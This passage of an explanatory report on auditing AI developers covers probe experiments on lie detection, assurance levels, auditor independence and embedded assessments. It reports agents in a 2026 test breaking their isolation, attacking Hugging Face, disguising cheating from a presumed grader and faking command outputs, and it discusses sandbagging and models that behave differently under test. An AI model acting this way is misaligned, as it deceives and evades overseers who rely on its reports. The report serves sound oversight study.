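If a hiring tool gives men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.45, the gap is 0.15. The researchers gave a probe between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses, and recorded how far its estimate was from the true gap. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access to the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from access is expected, because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore ask for more queries before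 asking to see inside it.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input, and the probe had to tell these substituted responses from honest ones. A bank, for example, might hide its rejection of one applicant by reporting its approval of a similar one. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and made the fraud hard to spot by substituting the response to the most similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

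They scored this task by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that always ranks the dishonest response higher scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had, because a bare "yes" contains no trace of the input that produced it. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. Access to more than the answer was essential for this task, but the average probe was far from reliable even with full access to the layers. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier.

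The third task was to detect lies by four published language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, where the number gives the size in billions of weights. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

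| Average AUROC | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer raised the score slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts did, and the best results needed both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. With only the text of the reply, the score was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, so access that is enough to audit one model may be too little for another.

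When lies are rare, a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Such a detector might catch 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 10 per cent of honest replies. If 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies were lies, the detector would flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. An auditor could use the flags to choose replies for closer reading, but not as proof of lying.

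The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as the model denying that it knew something when the user had stated a harmful purpose, or making a false claim about itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kinds used in training to 0.67 on new ones. For one new kind, in which pressure led the model to change its usual answer, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than chance. More training transcripts usually made performance on new kinds slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data. Larger probes helped a little.

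These were simulated audits, and the researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor wouldn't. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs. The language models were much closer to real products, but the lies used for training came from instructing a model to lie, not from a model that was already concealing information. A better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources. The grid also didn't test access beyond the hidden layers, so the small gains from deeper layers don't show how useful access to fine-tuning or training data would be.

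Goyal and colleagues' results therefore partly support Casper and colleagues. Outputs were enough to estimate fairness, given sufficient queries, but useless for detecting substituted answers. A law that required white-box access for every audit would expose more secrets than some audits need, and could still leave auditors short of data. It would be better for the law to specify the access, data and computing power auditors need for each criterion.

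### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels combine access with time, staff and methods, and specify how much deception an audit at each level could detect.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
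| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs and training data; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; all training data; a live view of major decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
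| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

Auditors at level 2 repeat some of the company's own tests and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, whereas auditors at level 1 take most of the company's statements on trust. But level 2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative. If a developer runs 50 internal systems and one of them lacks safeguards, an auditor who examines five at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing that one.

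Level 3 removes this gap by giving auditors access to everything, but they then need a way to check that the company hasn't withheld anything. One proposed check is compute accounting, in which auditors compare the computing power a company owns with the uses it reports. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its records account for 90 per cent of their capacity over a month. The remaining 10 per cent, equivalent to 10,000 chips for the whole month, could be idle time and repairs or a secret training run. To tell these apart, auditors would need records that the company can't alter, and the methods for producing them are still immature.

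At Level 4, auditors assume that the company may try to deceive them by every means available. Auditors would need chips that can prove what they have computed, and would take some apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control because they think rival states might one day need it to check each other's AI projects.

In January 2026 the paper predicted that level 2 would become achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors first agreed on common methods and ways to protect secrets. It gave uncertain dates of early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, both assuming heavy investment. The higher levels also need people and money that the field lacks. A level 3 audit would occupy several accredited organisations for years, and someone other than the developer would have to pay for it. By the paper's very rough estimates, an audit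 costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4.

### The Hugging Face investigation on this scale

The outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case to assess because its report describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into software through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

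Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they collaborated, whether they concealed their actions, and whether the test's design contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

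OpenAI gave the investigators over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not query the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

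The three outside investigators did find a way to check whether the data were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could match only 3 of those 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that its selection covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to the agent that had probably written them.

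Reading the transcripts was harder. There were far too many for three people, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One summary did not make clear that an attacking agent had disguised malicious code with a harmless description. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled the investigators. The transcripts themselves were also not fully reliable, since in about 7 per cent of them an agent had faked the output of a command.

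OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had over 100. METR stated that, apart from omissions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but it is more informative than no statement, because METR would have to lie to hide an important omission.

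METR did not assign the investigation an assurance level, and the scale fits audits of companies better than inquiries into incidents. By the scale's criteria, the work reached level 1 at most. The investigators had more direct evidence than level 1 requires and checked for themselves whether it was complete, which is closer to level 2. But they had only six days, a narrow scope and no access to the main model, and they depended on OpenAI to collect the data. The investigation gives good grounds for believing that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, but almost no assurance about OpenAI's safety practices, because the agreement excluded them.

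Cost would have limited many other evaluators. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. That amount alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire level 1 audit.

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. With this access, they could examine causes that the August report had to leave aside.

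### When a finding expires

People who rely on a sound audit finding can be misled if the system has since changed. Even if the model stays the same, the company may change the model's standing instructions, relax a filter, add web search or send some customers to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. If an auditor finds that a chatbot answers fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous requests, and the developer then connects it to a search engine, that figure may no longer hold.

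Under one proposal, a material change in the model version, the filter settings or the way customers access the model would suspend an audit finding until an auditor has reviewed it. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that no longer meets the requirements must seek an amendment to its approval.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. If every small adjustment suspended a finding, a developer that updates its chatbot daily would never have a valid one, but if only a new model did, the search engine would not be reviewed. Auditors could handle this by running a short test after each update. Suppose the chatbot's failure rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Repeating 300 requests would then produce about nine failures on average instead of three, usually enough to prompt a fuller review.

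Auditors at level 2 would record a statistical signature of the tested system's answers and compare it with the public version's to confirm that customers get the same system. Without this check, a finding could already be out of date when it is published.

### When a model recognises a test

A finding can also mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. Developers worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to avoid appearing dangerous. A model might also refuse a dangerous request because it looks like a test, then answer a similar one from a real customer.

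Even an imperfect ability to recognise tests could make an audit's statistics misleading. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in 5 per cent of real cases, but recognises 90 per cent of test requests and always refuses those. The auditor would measure a failure rate of about 0.5 per cent on average. In 22 per cent of audits with 300 requests, the auditor would see no failures and would wrongly conclude that the true rate was below 1 per cent.

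Researchers reported in 2025 that large language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, an ability they would need to behave differently during an audit. Goyal and colleagues cite this work as a reason to study manipulated audits. But a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and such a change is harder to demonstrate than recognition.

The Hugging Face attack is evidence of the second. The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts to see whether they had cheated. They had already worked out how to get the answers illegitimately, and many then tried to make the cheating look legitimate. Some warned newcomers not to look at the illicit answers, so that their transcripts would stay clean. OpenAI had not used such a grader. But the agents knew from their instructions that they were being scored,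 so the case doesn't show how well models recognise a disguised test.

Auditors have several partial remedies. They can make tests resemble real use, for example by basing them on real conversations, and compare the results with logs of ordinary use. They can also read the model's written reasoning. METR's investigators searched the transcripts for agents that planned to alter their reasoning to fool the grader and found none, although many planned to tamper with other parts of the record. Access to the model's internals may help too, but the probes performed poorly on new kinds of lie, so a probe that detects sandbagging in models trained to do it might miss sandbagging that arose in some other way.

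Auditors can currently seldom prove that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is another reason to give bad results more weight than good ones.

### The case for secrecy, and safeguards

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its filters. Training data may contain personal information, and privacy law or export controls may prevent a company from showing some material to some auditors. An auditor who works for several developers could carry one company's methods to another. Even query access has risks, because outsiders can use it to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of the model.

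The risk of theft is a stronger argument against letting auditors copy the weights than against letting them study the model. Casper and colleagues describe a controlled interface through which auditors can run any analysis they like but can't copy the weights. They say it allows the same attacks, inspection of activations and fine-tuning as full white-box access. If a developer can provide such an interface, the risk of theft alone gives it little reason to refuse these methods.

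Knowledge of how a model was trained is harder to contain than its weights, because auditors can't forget what they have read. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" reads a rival's confidential documents and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would give an advantage. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, or divide the material so that nobody sees all of it. Confidentiality agreements, liability for leaks and professional sanctions would deter carelessness. OpenAI used a version of this approach in the Hugging Face investigation, letting outsiders read the agents' unedited reasoning at its offices and then controlling how much they could publish.

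Secure testing environments could prevent the auditor from taking the model away and the developer from seeing the test questions and training the model to answer them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, built by the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small models not in commercial use. It is not yet clear that it would work at the size and speed a full audit needs.

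Some arguments for secrecy are overstated. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, citing testing inputs and outputs as an example. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues did not involve source code, but they show that outputs alone can be worthless when the company might be misreporting them.

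Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. If the developer in the weapons example claimed that staff review every alert within a day but would not show the logs, the auditor would not mark that criterion as met. An independent mediator could quickly decide whether the refusal was justified, so that a dispute over one set of records did not delay the rest of the audit.

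## What makes an auditor independent

Access lets an auditor find a fault, but outsiders learn of it only if the auditor is willing and free to report it. In practice, an auditor can be independent of a developer in some respects but not in others, although professional codes treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks.

### Where influence can enter

The developer in the weapons example could seek a favourable report on its chatbot without anyone lying. It could choose an auditor known for leniency, or offer a contract the auditor will want to renew. It could limit the audit to requests in English, delay the report until after the release, or supply only logs its own staff have picked. It could also offer jobs to the auditor's best people. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier developers already control most of these choices, including what evaluators assess, who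 does the testing, who pays and what becomes public.

Payment matters most when an auditor has few clients. If five developers each pay an auditor $1 million a year, losing one over a harsh report cuts its income by a fifth, and the report may also make the other four wary. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The firm ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

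An auditor who refuses payment may still need the developer's computers and models. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from control of its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but a provider's computing credits as only partly so. The sample is small, and most of the projects were not audits of frontier developers, but the same distinction applies to METR, which relies partly on free tokens from developers. An evaluator in that position may avoid findings that could endanger its supply, even if nobody threatens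 to cut it off.

Auditors' careers can also create conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company to become assessors may own shares that they can't yet sell. Someone with $1 million in such shares would lose $50,000 if an unfavourable report lowered the price by 5 per cent. Other assessors may hope to work for the developer later.

### Grading independence

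Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose replacing the yes-or-no judgement with three grades, each from 0 to 3. They designed their protocol for audits of AI agents and for audits in which an AI agent does some of the checking.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system (S) | Who could have falsified the evidence unnoticed (E) |
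|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the system itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The company or provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company engages and pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents records before outsiders can witness them |
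| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | No component that learned from data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three:

$$g = \min(P, S, E)$$

An auditor whom a regulator appoints and pays would score 3 for control. If this auditor ran the company's own model on the company's unverified account of events, the other two grades and the overall grade would be 0.

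The paper's main example is an agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders. The company's internal audit team checks it with a second agent, built on the same family of models, and uses logs that the provider controls. This audit scores 1, 0 and 1, so its overall grade is 0, the same as if the first agent had checked itself. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note that fooled the first agent would probably fool the second. An outside firm that used another vendor's model, a fixed program to match the invoices, and records from secure hardware would score 2, 3 and 3. Better technology could not raise its overall grade of 2, because the company would still choose and pay the auditor.

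The middle grade rests on a model of shared failure from reliability engineering. If two independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, both will miss the same fault only 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose the reviewers share a component that makes all of them miss a fraction $\gamma$ of faults. The chance that $k$ such reviewers all miss a fault is

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^{k}$$

where $q$ is each reviewer's chance of missing one of the other faults. Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. If $\gamma$ is 4.6 per cent, even a hundred similar reviewers would miss 4.6 per cent of faults, over four times as many as the two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive 4.6 per cent from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. They treat the figure as an upper limit, and the judges in that study were scoring text, not auditing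 anything.

The paper contains no measurements of real audits, and its estimates depend on assumed values. Taking the lowest of the three grades also hides improvements, since the internal team's audit gets the same grade as no audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that the three scales aren't strictly comparable, so readers learn more from the separate grades, which the protocol requires auditors to publish. Genuine evidence can also be incomplete. In one case the paper describes, a monitoring tool stopped reading web pages at about 8.4 million bytes, and a digital signature on such a record would prove only that nobody had changed it.

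The three people who carried out the Hugging Face investigation came from outside OpenAI, but they relied for much of their reading on agents running one of the models involved in the attack. That part of the work would get a low grade on the scale for shared components. The scale has no level for an outside auditor who, like METR in that case, works at the company's invitation without pay. It also barely covers who controls the audit's scope or the published report.

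### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that an auditor's terms of engagement affect its findings comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required such plants to have yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

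The researchers moved 233 randomly chosen plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers did back-checks, repeating a random sample of the auditors' measurements at the same plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

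Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so differences between honest and dishonest firms can't explain the result. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a typical plant from the median to the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made the largest reductions. Few studies of hospital inspection have linked changes in inspection to changes in outcomes this convincingly.

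The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants got all the parts at once. A developer that paid into a central fund but still chose its auditor might therefore benefit little. Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions, an instrument that could measure them, and a regulator with the power to punish plants, so a truthful report gave a plant a reason to clean up. For many AI risks, nobody has set a limit or knows how to measure the actual level of risk.

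Back-checks would transfer best to criteria that a second auditor can retest. Suppose an auditor invented 30 of the 300 results in the weapons example. A second auditor who repeated 30 of the tests at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one invented result. But a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so one mismatch wouldn't prove fraud. The second auditor would have to repeat requests several times or inspect the original records. A judgement about a company's safety culture would be much harder to check this way.

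Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. The trial is not evidence that today's AI evaluators falsify results. Many of them are nonprofits with a reputation to protect, and they don't yet compete for hundreds of routine contracts. The trial's findings are more relevant to the market that audit laws may create.

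### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor gives up some independence from the developer in return for evidence that outsiders rarely see. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded assessors could look for such behaviour while the company is training a model or using one internally. But they work on the company's premises and depend on its daily cooperation.

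In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began with staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and is paying for their work directly. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, admitted that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

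OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments later that month. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible if the finding is a working way around a safeguard, because attackers could use it. But a company could keep asking for more time, so a fixed deadline would be better.

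OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The main terms appear in announcements by OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce, some of which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms that support independence | Terms that limit it |
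|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two public reports; freedom to explain what it could not assess | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to and can ask it to redact evidence |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within that run | OpenAI and METR must agree on access and resources |
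| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception | No payment; editorial control of the report | OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It will publish some findings | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of a single agreement. Transluce staff were due to start six weeks of work in early December. They would have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies devices and workspace. It may reject Transluce staff over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish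 what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit. An unreleased model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and if Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, the public report could not include it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives can't settle. This could protect Transluce from a manager who wants to suppress a result, but the committee is part of the organisation being audited and has no duty to tell the public what Transluce finds.

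Apollo's terms deal with unfavourable findings more directly. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it would make the company look bad. The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's reports. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. This protects readers from mistaken gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which testimony Apollo can publish. Apollo may at least state that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain Apollo's working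 conditions essential to the pilot.

The agreements give the assessors less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but considers the September pledge unmet. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to speak to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

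Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of the work. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but it bases part of its case on a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Still, the terms differ enough that a single verdict on all four assessors would mislead. OpenAI controls the scope, but METR can choose what to look for within a run that OpenAI selected, and Apollo can report where OpenAI blocked it.

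Goodfire is the hardest to call an auditor, because its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that helps repair a system should not later judge whether the repair worked. Apollo could face a milder form of this problem, because it has worked with OpenAI on testing methods meant to stop models from scheming.

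### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors depend on employees who will tell them what is not in the documents. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, while it was negotiating its agreements. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

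Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and that some worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees and outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety out of public view. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing the contracts.

The public statements don't settle what happened. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee could break a rule on confidential information by telling an evaluator about a safety problem. OpenAI may have had good reason to punish a particular disclosure, and a company can't let every employee decide which secrets to share. But if staff don't know what they may say, they will probably say less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. The November agreements reduce this uncertainty for approved employees. If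 an employee without approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, which could deter people with something awkward to report.

### Remedies and their costs

With a pooled fund, developers would not pay their auditors directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the assessors. They cite the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

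Based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues, $10 million would buy at most ten audits at assurance level 2, so the smallest contributions would pay for few audits. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money, which could let developers shape the fund's rules. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked an audit could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would need a law. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, argues that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' favour. Fathom helped draft the federal bill on licensed verifiers, so it has a stake in that solution.

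If a public body assigned auditors, developers could no longer choose a lenient one. Auditors would be less well matched to their tasks, though, because a random draw might send a specialist in deception to examine biological safeguards. The body could draw only from auditors qualified for the task and let the developer object for stated reasons, such as a security risk. But if only two auditors were qualified, the developer could still guess which one it would get. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Each new team would need time to learn the developer's systems, which could disrupt an audit meant to last several years.

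METR refuses payment from AI companies, which removes one motive for leniency and requires no new institution. Refusing payment is easier for an organisation with generous donors. According to CNBC, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Few small evaluators could do the same, and donors can change their priorities. An unpaid auditor may also soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

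Cooling-off periods stop assessors from taking a job with a developer soon after examining it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include them, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest. They can make recruitment difficult in a small field, because skilled engineers may avoid auditing if it closes off better-paid work for a year or two. Paying assessors to wait could help, but it would make each audit more expensive. Cooling-off periods also don't address shares from a previous job, which assessors would have to sell or place beyond their control before they start.

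Legal protection would help auditors who have no agreement with the developer. Researchers who probe a model can lose their accounts or face legal threats, and Adan and colleagues cite calls for a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test in good faith from such treatment. In the weapons example, it could protect a researcher who breaks the terms of use by splitting a dangerous request across several accounts. An attacker could also claim to be testing in good faith, so the law would need conditions, such as registering the test beforehand and reporting faults privately first. A safe harbour would protect auditors against action by developers but, unlike the liability shield in the federal draft of June 2026, it would not protect them against claims by victims.

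Employees who speak to auditors need protection too. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. A similar rule could let employees give safety information to a named auditor, who would have to keep it confidential. The rule would also make it harder for companies to discipline someone who used the channel to leak unrelated secrets. A law can't easily make a developer renew an auditor's contract, so legal protection works best when someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

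### When auditors and developers think alike

An auditor with no financial ties can still share a developer's assumptions. People who test frontier systems often read the same research as the developers' safety staff and worry about the same dangers. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. They think that when evaluators work inside companies on the companies' terms, they make a narrow, developer-centred view of evaluation seem normal.

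Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an older software engineering experiment in which researchers compared 27 versions of a program that people had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, although they had no code in common. People can find the same cases difficult, or accept the same mistake in their instructions. Two evaluation teams might similarly overlook the same danger because neither had thought of it.

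A shared outlook probably affects which questions auditors ask more than the answers they reach. The November agreements all concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring during training and internal use. That focus is reasonable after the Hugging Face attack, but it leaves out harms such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Kalkar and colleagues find the same emphasis on catastrophic risks in American laws and bills. They would have lawmakers decide which risks need regulation, so that evaluators could not turn their own priorities into public policy.

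Shared concerns can also make auditors stricter. Someone who believes a model might escape human control has a strong reason to report signs of it. METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic about how reliably the company would notice hidden bad intentions. Most of the relevant expertise comes from this community, so excluding its members would leave few people able to do the work. A more practical check is to have two teams with different backgrounds list the risks to examine before seeing each other's lists. If the lists hardly differ, a third team from another field, such as medicine or consumer protection, might notice what both have missed. Anthropic's choice of Faculty may bring in a different outlook, although Anthropic is paying for the work.

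## What users find when they take part in audits

Auditors and developers who think alike may overlook the same faults, so some researchers have asked ordinary users to look for them too. Someone who knows a language, craft or community well can spot an error that an engineer would mistake for a good answer. Recent studies show that users can quickly find convincing faults. The studies don't show how often experts would have missed those faults, and none reports that a developer fixed one.

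### What counts as user auditing

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "user auditing" for any audit in which users take an active part, whether or not developers or other experts work alongside them. Users try inputs, study the outputs and explain what seems wrong and for whom. They usually supply evidence for an audit without completing one, as do red-teamers who work without a stated criterion.

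Suppose the chemistry tutor gives a student a wrong safety instruction in Portuguese. If she tells the university, she is making a complaint about her own experience. If she then asks the tutor the same twenty questions in Portuguese and English and reports how the answers differ, she is auditing it. In paid crowd-testing, a company hires people, often through an online platform, to run tests it has designed. In a bug bounty, it offers a reward for each valid fault that falls within its published rules.

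These categories overlap. All seven developers in Deng and colleagues' first interviews used crowd-work platforms to find outside testers. In 2021, Twitter offered a bounty to users who found bias in its image-cropping program.

Experts can also audit a system on users' behalf. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call their method in *AISPA* "user-centric", but experts did the auditing with help from a language model. They examined the system prompts of 88 commercial products. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that a company gives a model before any user types. About 40 per cent of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. Users might have noticed the effects of these instructions but could not have read them.

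### From chance discoveries to organised audits

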